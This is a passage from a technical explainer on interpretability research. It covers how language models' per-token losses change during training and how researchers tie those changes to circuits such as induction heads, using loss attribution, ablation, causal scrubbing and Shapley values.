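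Context-based circuits may seem to have little effect on when tokens are learned partly because the definition of age of acquisition favours word frequency. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of about 15.6 bits. If a token's loss eventually reaches 4 bits, the halfway point that marks its age of acquisition is 9.8 bits. A token that accounts for one in every 800 has a loss of 9.6 bits in a model that predicts from word frequencies alone, so it passes halfway before the model uses any context. A copying circuit could later lower its loss from 9 bits to 4 without changing its age of acquisition.

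A token can also have an early age even if the model never learns it. Among 122 tokens with very early ages and very improbable short phrases, 96% never improved on random guessing by more than 5%. Their ages came from a slight dip in loss early on. Anyone grouping tokens by when they are learned should therefore first discard those whose loss drops only slightly.

Similar curves appear in models without attention. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared a transformer with Mamba and RWKV, using six random seeds for each and the same training text in the same order across architectures. From step 80 of 4,000 onward, any two of these models' log-probabilities for the test words had a correlation of at least 0.93. All three architectures first matched word frequencies and then the statistics of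 progressively longer phrases. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may be the main cause of this sequence, and perhaps the decisive one.

If so, tokens could improve together because of how often certain phrases occur, whichever circuits a model uses to learn them. But the comparison is a weak test for copying. The test words come from sentences with no capitalised word after the first, which excludes most names, and a single sentence offers little to copy from. A high correlation at one checkpoint can also arise just because all models find common words easy and rare words hard, even if the losses on individual tokens don't drop at the same time.

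### From a common time to a common circuit

None of the three values in a sigmoid fit refers to a component of the model, so the fit can't show whether a drop in loss came from copying, grammar or a newly learned fact. This is true even if the losses on 900 tokens all drop as induction heads form.

Some tokens will fall in any given window by chance, and there are more of them early in training, when learning times are dense. Suppose, as in the example above, that learning times range from 0.1 to 300 billion training tokens and their density falls as a^(−1.5). About 6% of tokens then have learning times between 2.5 and 5 billion, even if no circuit forms in that window. If induction heads add another 3%, the group contains 9% of all tokens, and two thirds of the group is unrelated to induction heads. A narrower window helps only until it becomes shorter than the gap between checkpoints or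 the uncertainty in the fitted times.

Repeating the training with new seeds rules out chance coincidences in timing, but not those due to a shared prerequisite such as layer composition, which would recur in every run. Reproducible curves are therefore necessary for the argument but not enough to identify the responsible circuit.

The sigmoid fits one main drop per token, which is also a problem because some tokens improve through several separately learned mechanisms but get only one learning time. If a surname's loss falls by 5 nats when the model learns how common it is and by another 2 when induction heads form, the fitted learning time will probably match the first drop, leaving the surname out of the induction group. A token like "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", whose loss rises when induction heads form, fits even less well if its loss fell earlier in training.

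Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested how much grouping by loss curves can miss. They trained a small transformer to add two three-digit numbers, a task whose skills are known in advance. Predicting a digit of the answer requires adding the right pair of digits and sometimes carrying a 1 from the previous column. They then clustered the loss curves of 5,000 output digits.

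The clusters largely matched the position of the digit in the answer, because the model learned different positions at different times. They didn't separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't, so a researcher who relied on them would have missed carrying, which is also a real skill. Even in the best cluster for carrying, only 51% of the digits needed a carry, compared with roughly half of the digits in random sums.

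Kangaslahti and colleagues found carrying by further splitting each change in loss between two checkpoints among the many directions in which the model's weights moved. For each direction, their method multiplies the slope of a token's loss by the distance the weights moved, then adds a correction for curvature. Summing these contributions over training gives each token one curve per direction. When they clustered the curves, 97% of the digits in the best cluster involved a carry.

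This is good evidence that changes in the weights contain information that the timing of the loss doesn't. It doesn't locate a circuit, because one direction can involve small changes to every head and layer. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curves most sharply, regardless of which components those directions involve.

### What would tie a group to a circuit

One check is whether the group contains the tokens that the proposed circuit should affect. If repeated word pairs make up 60% of the tokens that improve during the transition but only 30% of the text, copying becomes a more plausible explanation. The tokens that get worse should also fit the explanation. For induction heads, many of them should be failed copies like "Potter". Another check is to look at the same tokens in a one-layer transformer. If their losses drop there at about the same time, induction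 heads can't be necessary for the drop.

Changing the training mixture could help show whether two sets of tokens improve together by coincidence or because of a common cause. If both sets rely on the same new circuit, a mixture that makes the circuit form earlier should make the model learn both sets earlier. If the timing was a coincidence, the learning time of one set may change without the other. This test doesn't rule out a shared prerequisite, because learning the prerequisite earlier could also make the model learn everything that depends on it earlier.

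Ablation connects the timing to a component more directly. Olsson and colleagues subtracted the loss vector at the start of the transition from the one at the end and scaled the result to length one, calling it the before-and-after vector. They then ablated each head separately and measured how the losses on the same 10,000 tokens changed. The dot product of these changes with the before-and-after vector shows whether ablating the head moves the losses in the same direction as the transition did or in the opposite one.

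For example, suppose the transition changes the losses on three tokens by −3.0, +1.0 and −0.5 nats, and ablating a head afterwards changes them by +2.0, −0.6 and +0.1. The before-and-after vector is the first list divided by its Euclidean length, 3.2, and its dot product with the second list is −2.08. Since the transition moved the losses by 3.2 in this direction, the ablation undoes 65% of that movement. It undoes 60% of the improvement in the average loss, because the summed loss fell by 2.5 nats in the transition and rises by 1.5 after the ablation. The two percentages differ because the dot product gives more weight to tokens with larger changes.

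In the small models that Olsson and colleagues tested, the dot product was negative for induction heads, so removing them partly reversed the changes in loss during the transition. Unlike a shared learning time, this result is specific to the head removed. It also covers tokens that got worse during the transition, since an ablation that lowers the loss on "Potter" counts towards the reversal. But a single dot product can hide tokens whose loss moved in the same direction both times, so the changes within the group are worth checking token by token.

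Researchers can also group tokens directly by their relation to components. *Structural Inference* (2025) does this with susceptibilities, which measure how strongly a component responds to a small change in the training data and can be split into a contribution from each token. It applied principal component analysis to these scores for a small model, and the second principal component separated the heads of the model's induction circuit from the other heads. That circuit consists of two induction heads, two previous-token heads and one head that attends to the current token.

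*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks these susceptibility scores through training and averages them over tokens with the same pattern, such as those that induction could predict. The induction circuit in its model forms in two stages that end at steps 9,000 and 17,500 of about 50,000. With scores for tokens and heads at each stage, a researcher can check whether the tokens that improve are the ones most closely linked to the forming heads. But susceptibilities aren't measured in nats of lost performance, so measuring how much of the loss improvement comes from the circuit still requires removing it or training without it.

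## Tokens that depend on several mechanisms

Fitting one learning time to each token works best if a single mechanism improves each prediction. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls such tokens monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on one gene. A token is polygenic if several separately learned mechanisms improve its prediction.

The terms belong to a theory in which models learn discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, roughly in order of how often they are useful. If every token were monogenic, each mechanism would have its own tokens, and the loss would be a sum over mechanisms, each weighted by its fraction of the text. A slice share would then also be a mechanism's share. Michaud and colleagues derived a scaling law from this assumption and built a synthetic task that satisfies it.

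"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports the loss of Pythia models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most of the tokens inspected, it improved at several sizes, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic, meaning that predicting them depends on several mechanisms.

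Neither pattern is conclusive. Michaud and colleagues caution that without several random seeds at each model size, an apparent jump may be noise. Chang and colleagues compared five training runs and found that many sudden changes recurred at similar points. This partly addresses the concern for jumps during training, but not for jumps between model sizes. Gradual improvement is also ambiguous, because a single mechanism could get slightly better at every size. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that treating learning as smooth may be simpler than assuming that most tokens depend on many discrete skills.

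### Crediting one mechanism with another's work

In the earlier surname example, 5 nats of improvement came from word frequency and 2 from induction heads, so the correct contribution for copying is 2 nats. Grouping by learning time attributed none of the improvement to copying, while the slice share for repeated text attributes all 7 nats to it.

More data doesn't fix this, because similar tokens have errors in the same direction. If a text of 1,000 tokens contains 100 such surnames, the slice contributes 0.7 nats to the improvement in average loss, but copying contributes only 0.2 nats.

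Michaud and colleagues also sorted 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters by their gradients. A token's gradient measures how steeply the loss on that token changes with each weight in the model. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses some of the same weights to predict them. Most clusters involved predicting the same token for a similar reason, but some involved a more abstract task, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

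Each token still goes into only one cluster, which Michaud and colleagues admit is probably unrealistic. They also used only tokens that their smallest model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats. Tokens with almost no loss are the most common, but tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits contribute most of the average loss, so these clusters can't account for most of it.

### Splitting the loss on a single token

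The alternative is to divide each token's improvement between several causes. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss change allocation, which splits the change in loss at each training step among the model's weights. It multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by the distance that weight moved:

ΔL ≈ g_1 Δθ_1 + g_2 Δθ_2 + … + g_K Δθ_K

Here g_j is the slope for weight j and Δθ_j is its movement. A term is negative if the weight's movement helped to lower the loss and positive if it raised the loss. Like the contributions of slices, the terms are in nats and approximately add up to the total change in loss.

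Kangaslahti and colleagues adapted this in POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), their method for finding carrying. POLCA splits the loss on individual tokens and uses directions instead of single weights. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights at once. The method has three steps.

1. At successive checkpoints, the researchers compute how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move. From each checkpoint they take the direction of greatest curvature, among those at right angles to every direction already chosen.
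2. For each token and direction, they multiply slope by distance and add the curvature correction, which is ½ × curvature × distance². Computing every token's curvature would take too long, so they estimate it from the curvature of the average loss.
3. They sum these contributions over training and cluster the resulting curves separately for each direction, so a token can belong to several groups.

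In an invented example with two directions, the slope of a token's loss is −2 along the first and +0.5 along the second. The weights move 0.1 in each direction. The first movement contributes −2 × 0.1 = −0.20 nats and the second +0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05, so the loss falls by 0.15 nats. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only this net fall, not that the second movement made the prediction worse.

The correction can matter even over this short distance. If the slope along the first direction flattens from −2 to −1 during the movement, the curvature is 10 and the correction is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = +0.05, which changes the first contribution from −0.20 to −0.15 nats.

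Similarly, if the model gets better at predicting names in general while its new induction heads favour "Dursley", the loss on "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" might hardly change, although the model has learned two things that affect it. Opposing changes are common among individual weights. In the small image classifiers that Lan and colleagues studied, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss helped lower it at an average training step.

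### Tests on arithmetic and English

The addition model has three layers and 9.5 million parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained it for 10,000 steps and chose one direction every 200 steps, 50 in total. They computed each token's contributions every 20 steps according to the main text, or every 5 according to their list of settings. The first direction separated the thousands digit from the others, and the second produced a cluster in which 90% of the digits needed a carry.

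They also clustered several other kinds of curve for comparison. In the table, a late breakthrough is a sudden change after step 1,000, when the average loss has already flattened. The third column leaves out digits that the clustering algorithm discarded as outliers.

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the best cluster | Fraction of all carries in that cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
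|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation, single weights | 79% | 77% | 2% |
| POLCA, random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |
| POLCA without the correction | 95% | 77% | 31% |
| POLCA | 97% | 74% | 36% |

In the row for random directions, one direction gives a cluster that is 90% carries, even though a random direction mixes weights from all over the network without regard to what they do. A clean cluster along a direction is therefore poor evidence that the direction corresponds to a mechanism. Choosing directions by curvature mainly helps to find changes late in training.

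The comparison is also slightly unfair to ordinary loss. The researchers used arithmetic labels to pick POLCA's best cluster from up to 50 directions, while ordinary loss gives only one set of clusters to choose from. In natural text, nobody knows in advance which cluster to look for.

For English, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of Wikipedia, and tracked 12,600 tokens every 200 steps. They started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contains "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

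The loss on some clusters falls as the loss on others rises. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them (as in "Paris, the capital") moves the opposite way from the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The falls are generally larger than the opposing rises. An average over both groups would hide much of this movement.

Adding up these clusters doesn't measure what a direction contributes, because Kangaslahti and colleagues removed every token whose loss rose overall along the direction before clustering the rest. On average, they removed more than half of the English tokens. This filter makes sense for finding skills, but it leaves out the harm the direction does, much as a slice of successful repeats leaves out "Potter".

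The English results also show little about copying. The labels depend on the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, so a cluster of names copied from 200 tokens back would probably look like any other cluster of nouns. The model may not have had induction heads, because in Olsson and colleagues' models these heads formed only after billions of training tokens.

### Why a direction isn't a circuit

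The contributions depend on which directions researchers choose. In the two-direction example, the weights moved equally far along both directions, so their path was a diagonal. If we take that diagonal as one direction and the line at right angles to it as the other, the first contributes the whole −0.15 nats and the second contributes nothing, because the weights didn't move along it. The opposing +0.05 disappears, although the model, the token and the training step are the same. To interpret the +0.05 as a real conflict between two mechanisms, we need an independent reason to think the original directions correspond to mechanisms.

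The fifty chosen directions may also miss most of the learning, since they are a tiny part of a space with 9.5 million dimensions. The reason for using so few comes partly from Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), who found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that the gradient soon lies mostly within a few directions of high curvature. But Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) found in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* that training stalls when each update keeps only its component along those directions. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), training along only the remaining directions lowered the loss just as ordinary training did.

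We can picture the loss as a narrow valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The gradient points mostly across the valley, where the slope is steepest, but moving that way only bounces the weights from side to side. Lasting progress comes from moving along the floor. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives separate limits on the step size for movement across the valley and along it. Which limit is stricter depends on how closely the gradient lines up with the steep directions.

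Kangaslahti and colleagues know about this problem and discard directions that don't lower the average loss over training. But they don't report how much of the total change in loss is captured by the directions they keep. Anyone calculating a circuit's share needs that number first, because a direction could account for 80% of the change those directions capture but only 8% of the token's actual improvement.

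Widely spaced checkpoints are another source of error. Lan and colleagues found that using only the slope at the start of each step misstated the total change in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%, even though they calculated it at every training step. They reduced the error to below 0.3% by also measuring the slope at the middle and end of each step, and at more points in between where necessary.

POLCA uses the slope at the start of each interval plus an approximate correction, and each interval in the English experiment covers 200 steps. The learning rate was at least 100 times lower than in the image classifiers, which should make the error smaller. Kangaslahti and colleagues report only one error figure, a root-mean-square error of 0.145 for the approximated correction, measured on 400 tokens. This is hard to interpret without knowing how large the correction usually is. They also report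 that the curves with and without the correction are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99987, assuming that two column labels in their table were swapped, which seems likely. This shows that the correction is small, but not that the contributions add up to the true change in loss.

One circuit can need many directions. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) broke the weights of a toy induction-head model into simple learned parts, each a direction in weight space. The circuit used 16 parts across six weight matrices, 11 of them in a single matrix that determines what the second-layer head copies. One direction can also involve several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the learned parts in attention layers usually spanned more than one head, including those for attending to the previous token. A list of heads may therefore not match the model's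 mechanisms exactly.

### Credit depends on the order of learning

Even with the right directions and no approximation error, the contributions could differ from how much each mechanism lowers the trained model's loss.

Let x and y measure how far the previous-token head and the induction head have formed, from 0 to 1, and suppose that together they lower the loss on a token by x × y nats. If the previous-token head forms completely before the induction head starts, the loss doesn't change while it forms, so its contribution is zero and the induction head's is 1 nat. If both form together at the same rate, each contributes half a nat. The trained model is identical in both cases, and removing either head would raise the loss by 1 nat.

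When either of two redundant heads could produce the full reduction in loss alone, loss change allocation credits all of it to the head that formed first, even though the trained model would perform equally well without that head. The method describes how the loss fell during training, not how much the trained model depends on each part.

A part's measured contribution to the loss doesn't predict what would happen if that part had never learned. In one image classifier, Lan and colleagues found that changes to the first and last layers' weights raised the loss over the full training run. Freezing the last layer at its initial values improved the final result, as we might expect, but freezing the first layer didn't, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less.

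### Splitting the loss by named component

More recent methods avoid some of these problems by splitting the loss among layers instead of abstract directions. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025) split each change in loss among weights, training examples and training steps, measuring the slope at 100 points along each step. For a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the resulting contributions reproduced an average change in loss of 0.0006 nats with an error of less than 0.01%. But they tested this on one simulated training step at each of 37 checkpoints, so the result doesn't cover the real changes between checkpoints. They state that the method isn't designed to give causal explanations, and they leave circuits to future work.

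Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, applied the method to passages that Pythia models had memorised, then tested the results by ablation. They compared memorised passages that occur more than five times in the training data with rarer ones, and with passages the models hadn't memorised. Updates from other training text tended to raise the loss on the frequent passages, especially in the lowest layers. The models seem to need repeated exposure to these passages because they keep partly forgetting them, which a falling loss curve doesn't show.

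The ablations show why high scores need a causal test. Many of the highest-scoring weights were in the input embeddings, but zeroing them damaged predictions on the other passages as quickly as it removed the memorised text. When the researchers excluded the embeddings, zeroing a tiny fraction of the weights in a 1-billion-parameter model removed the memorisation and raised the loss on the other passages by less than 0.1 nats. In models up to that size, intervening on a single attention head was enough to remove the memorisation.

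Of these methods, this one comes closest to tying the loss on a group of tokens to a named component. It still relies on simulated updates. It also omits the effect of momentum, the part of each update carried over from earlier steps, because the Pythia models don't come with the necessary records. Eichin and colleagues excluded passages that repeat themselves, so their results are about recalling training data, not copying from the context.

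Researchers could apply the same approach to induction heads by adding up the contributions of each head's weights to the loss on repeated tokens. A head's total doesn't depend on how researchers choose directions within its weights, which removes part of the arbitrariness. The model in *Embryology of a Language Model* would be convenient to start with, because it has only 16 heads, its induction and previous-token heads are already known, and there are versions from four random seeds. Researchers could use the totals to choose which heads to ablate, and use the ablations to measure how much the trained model relies on those heads.

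## Removing a circuit and measuring the loss on each token

Ablation turns a difference between slices into a causal measurement. Researchers run a model over a text and save the loss on every token, then disable the circuit and run the same model over the same text. The other weights, the text and the target tokens are identical in both runs, so any change in loss comes from the removal:

d_i = ℓ_i,ablated − ℓ_i,intact

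The average of d_i within each slice shows where the model relied on the circuit, and the average over the whole text is the numerator of the removal share.

In the following invented example, researchers ablate an induction head and sort the tokens by whether the head had anything to copy.

| Slice | Fraction of tokens | Intact loss | Ablated loss | Change | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
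| Copying would be right | 10% | 1.50 | 3.30 | +1.80 | +0.18 |
| Copying would be wrong | 15% | 3.90 | 3.70 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Nothing to copy | 75% | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| All tokens | 100% | 3.135 | 3.315 | +0.18 | +0.18 |

The loss rises where copying was right and falls where it was wrong, as we'd expect from removing an induction head. The increase in the last slice is harder to explain, because an induction head contributes almost nothing when it finds no match. Some of it may come from looser matching, such as translation. The rest is probably damage from the ablation itself, which could account for up to a sixth of the total effect.

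### What to put in the head's place

Disabling a head means replacing its output, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a head writes 12 in one direction when it finds a match and 8 when it doesn't, and each happens half the time.

Zero ablation changes the head's output from 12 to 0. But later layers have adapted to getting about 10 from this head whatever the text, so zero ablation removes that constant as well as the information about the match. Mean ablation changes the 12 to 10, which removes only the information. In resample ablation, researchers run the model on an unrelated text and insert the head's output from that run, so the 12 either stays the same or becomes 8. The head does produce these values, but they can carry false information. For example, an induction head's output from an article about Ada Lovelace might raise the probability of "Lovelace" in the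 middle of *Harry Potter*.

Olsson and colleagues used a variant of zero ablation that they call pattern-preserving. They ran the intact model and saved all its attention weights. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing every head to use the saved weights. Later heads therefore attended to the same positions as before, but no longer received the ablated head's output from those positions.

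This matters most for the previous-token head, which mainly helps the induction head find the right position in the induction circuit's copying task. An ordinary ablation of the previous-token head stops the copying, but after a pattern-preserving ablation the induction head still attends to the right token and can copy it. The second method therefore makes the previous-token head look nearly irrelevant to copying, when it is in fact necessary.

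*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does the reverse, making the ablated heads attend equally to every position so far. An induction head ablated this way would still copy a little from each of those positions, so the increase in loss would measure the value of finding the match, not the value of copying as a whole.

| Ablation | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The head's entire output | All other components, now without the head's usual average output |
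| Mean | Changes in the output from text to text | The average output |
| Resample | The connection between the output and the current text | A realistic output with information from another text |
| Pattern-preserving zero | The output, including what later heads would collect from it | The head's influence on where later heads attend |
| Uniform attention | The head's choice of where to attend | Copying from an average of all positions so far |

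### Induction heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues disabled one head at a time at checkpoints throughout training and measured how each ablation changed the in-context learning score. They ran over 50,000 ablations. A six-layer model has 72 heads, so ablating each one at 200 checkpoints takes 14,400 ablations.

In ablations of the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because ablating an induction head leaves in place any other mechanisms that formed during the same period. It also makes it less likely, at least in these models, that other mechanisms gradually took over while the in-context learning score stayed constant.

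The result is more convincing because the induction heads in the attention-only models form in the last layer, so no later heads could compensate for their removal. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, induction heads form more often in the second-to-last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most form in the first half of the network, which leaves many later layers that could respond to an ablation.

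Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations only suggestive evidence about most in-context learning in models with MLP layers, where the effects of separate heads are no longer additive. They also couldn't explain some of their results. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that isn't an induction head appeared in the second half of training, and ablating it also partly reversed the changes in token losses from the transition, so this effect isn't unique to induction heads.

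They did not ablate heads in their full-scale models because of the computation required. Larger models have more heads, and each ablation takes longer. They estimate that the computation for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model 1,000 times as large needs about 10,000 times as much.

These ablations measure a head's effect on the in-context learning score, not on the aggregate loss. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both token 50 and token 500, the score doesn't change, even though the model is much worse. To find a head's share of an aggregate improvement, researchers need to average the changes in loss over all positions.

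### Why two measures of in-context learning disagree

In larger models, the importance of induction heads depends on how researchers define in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. If a prompt contains "hot → cold" and "tall → short", an FV head might represent "give the opposite" rather than any particular word. They tested 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

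To find FV heads, they wrote prompts with ten examples each and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with unshuffled answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for FV. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating them could also remove some copying.

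They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model, with random heads as a control. To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector (FV) heads, they also ablated induction heads while skipping any in the top 2% for FV score, and ablated FV heads while skipping any in the top 2% for induction score. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks and the in-context learning score, which they call token-loss difference, on 10,000 excerpts from the Pile.

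| Heads ablated, with exclusion | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | About the same effect as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrinks with size |
| FV heads | Large drop, especially in larger models | Smaller effect than induction heads in models above 345 million parameters |

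In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, ablating either kind changed the token-loss difference only slightly more than ablating random heads did.

The two measures disagree partly because they test different tokens. Few-shot accuracy uses only answers to a demonstrated task. An induction head can't copy "short" as the opposite of "tall" if "short" doesn't appear in the prompt. Ordinary text contains many repeats but few demonstrated tasks. If one token in 500 depends on a demonstrated task, and ablating FV heads raises the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, that adds 0.006 nats to the average loss. FV heads could therefore be essential for few-shot learning and still barely affect the average.

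Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.30, the loss rises by 0.29 nats but accuracy stays the same. When the top two answers are close in probability, a much smaller change can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Without exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that this effect came mostly from induction heads that also carry task information. Exclusion is useful for comparing the two mechanisms, but not for measuring the removal share of all induction heads, because it leaves those heads out.

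Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference in small models, so these results don't contradict their findings. But the shrinking gap between the two kinds of head makes it riskier to assume that induction heads account for most of that difference in much larger models.

### Scoring an explanation by the loss it preserves

Causal scrubbing tests whether researchers have understood how a head works, which ablating the head doesn't do. Researchers first state what information each part of the circuit uses. They then resample all other information, replacing it with values from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change.

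The method's developers tested it on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including two induction heads. On their test tokens, the intact model's loss was 0.160. Resampling the induction heads' entire output raised it to 0.213. They scored each explanation by how much of this gap of 0.053 it recovered:

score = (L_ablated − L_scrubbed) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

They chose test tokens by the current token, meaning the one just before the token being predicted. For each current token, they compared two simple predictors on a large collection of web text. One used only how often each token follows the current one in general. The other also used what had followed it earlier in the same text. They kept the current tokens for which the second predictor did better on average. The resulting set is a trigger slice, so it includes positions where copying gives the wrong answer.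 The explanations recovered less of the loss on all tokens than on this slice.

The first explanation was the standard account of an induction head, in which the query and the value (the information that the head copies) come only from the token at each position, and the key comes only from the previous-token head. The researchers scrubbed the inputs to the queries, keys and values separately, then all three together.

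| Information the explanation keeps | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the typical attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus the full behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified, the fourth back to its typical attention | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

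The standard account recovered only 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The query was its weakest part. One likely reason is that induction heads match more than one token. The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when "urs" appears a second time, the "D" before it also matches, which makes "ley" a safer prediction.

Three of the first-layer heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. Since every copy has the same embedding, attending to an earlier one gives the same result as attending to the current one. The last explanation in the table therefore replaces their full behaviour with a simple rule. It scores 86% instead of 91%, but is much more specific about how the circuit works. An explanation that treated everything as relevant would score 100% without showing how the circuit works. Adding a rule for when the previous-token head skips over things like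 quotation marks raised the score to 89%.

The combined score is close to the product of the three separate scores in every row. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. We'd expect roughly this if copying needs all three parts to work. It means several fairly good partial explanations can combine into a poor one.

The score uses average loss, so an explanation can also score well when scrubbing lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others. Comparing the scrubbed and intact losses on each token would reveal this.

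### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose that removing either of two heads alone raises the loss by 0.02 nats and removing both raises it by 0.20. Adding the separate results gives an estimate of 0.04 nats for the pair, a fifth of their actual joint contribution.

| Measure | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing the head alone | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cost of removing it after the other | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
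| Shapley value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The heads can be removed in two orders, so each head's Shapley value is the average increase in loss when it is removed, over both orders: (0.02 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.10 nats. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the loss for every combination of heads, which means 1,024 combinations for ten heads and over a million for twenty. Researchers with larger circuits therefore have to sample some of the orders.

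Shapley values can also hide how the heads work together. If a previous-token head and an induction head are both necessary for copying, and removing either or both raises the loss by 0.20 nats, each again has a Shapley value of 0.10. But these heads depend on each other, while the first pair could largely replace each other. The increases in loss from removing each head alone and both together distinguish the two cases, so they are worth reporting even if a researcher also wants shares that add up to the total.

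Two heads can be redundant even if neither one's output changes when the other is removed. Suppose two induction heads each multiply the odds of the right token by ten, and the intact model gives that token a probability of 99.8%. Removing one head lowers the probability to 97.8%, and removing both lowers it to 81.6%. The loss rises by about 0.02 nats after the first removal and by 0.20 nats in total, because the intact model was almost certain of the token. The heads' effects add up exactly in the scores that the model converts into probabilities, but not in the loss.

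Ablating all the circuit's heads together therefore usually gives the best estimate of the whole circuit's contribution. This larger intervention can cause more general damage, so researchers should also ablate random sets of the same number of heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

### When later layers compensate

Other components sometimes respond to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might teach the network to work without them.

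Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for individual attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, where they call it self-repair. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the correct token's score without passing through later layers. If a head adds 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

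One experiment resample-ablated each head in Pythia-1B in turn, using a million tokens from the Pile. The rest of the model partly compensated for the removal of many heads, and the same happened in later layers of other models. But the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so its prediction improved without the head. An average repair rate therefore can't correct the ablated loss on individual tokens.

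Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is less of a problem for deciding which heads belong to a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. It is a bigger problem for calculating a share, which depends on the exact size of the effect. They also report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired.

Some self-repair comes from heads that suppress copying. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied such a head in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

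McDougall and colleagues identified this role by comparing losses token by token. Half of the head's total benefit came from the 5% of tokens where mean-ablating it raised the loss most. In a sample of these tokens, 80% were cases of copy suppression. When the researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect remained. They measured the effect by how much the model's full set of next-token probabilities changed, rather than by loss, so that improvements on some tokens couldn't cancel harm on others.

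If researchers ablate a copying head, the suppressing head has less to suppress. Suppose a copying head adds 2.0 to a token's score and later components subtract 1.4 in response. Ablating the copying head removes both effects, so the score falls by only 0.6. This drop correctly measures what the model loses without the head, but it greatly understates how much the head copies. To measure the copying itself, researchers can hold later components at their original outputs while they ablate the head.

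McDougall and colleagues measured how later heads compensate when earlier heads are ablated. They used sentences that introduce John and Mary and stop where Mary is giving something to someone, so the next word should be "John". When they ablated the three main heads that copy the name, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Other heads that had contributed little before began to copy "John".

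The two suppressing heads also compensate for each other. When researchers ablate the first, more unsuppressed copying reaches the second, which then suppresses more of it. Ablating them one at a time can therefore underestimate the effect of each.

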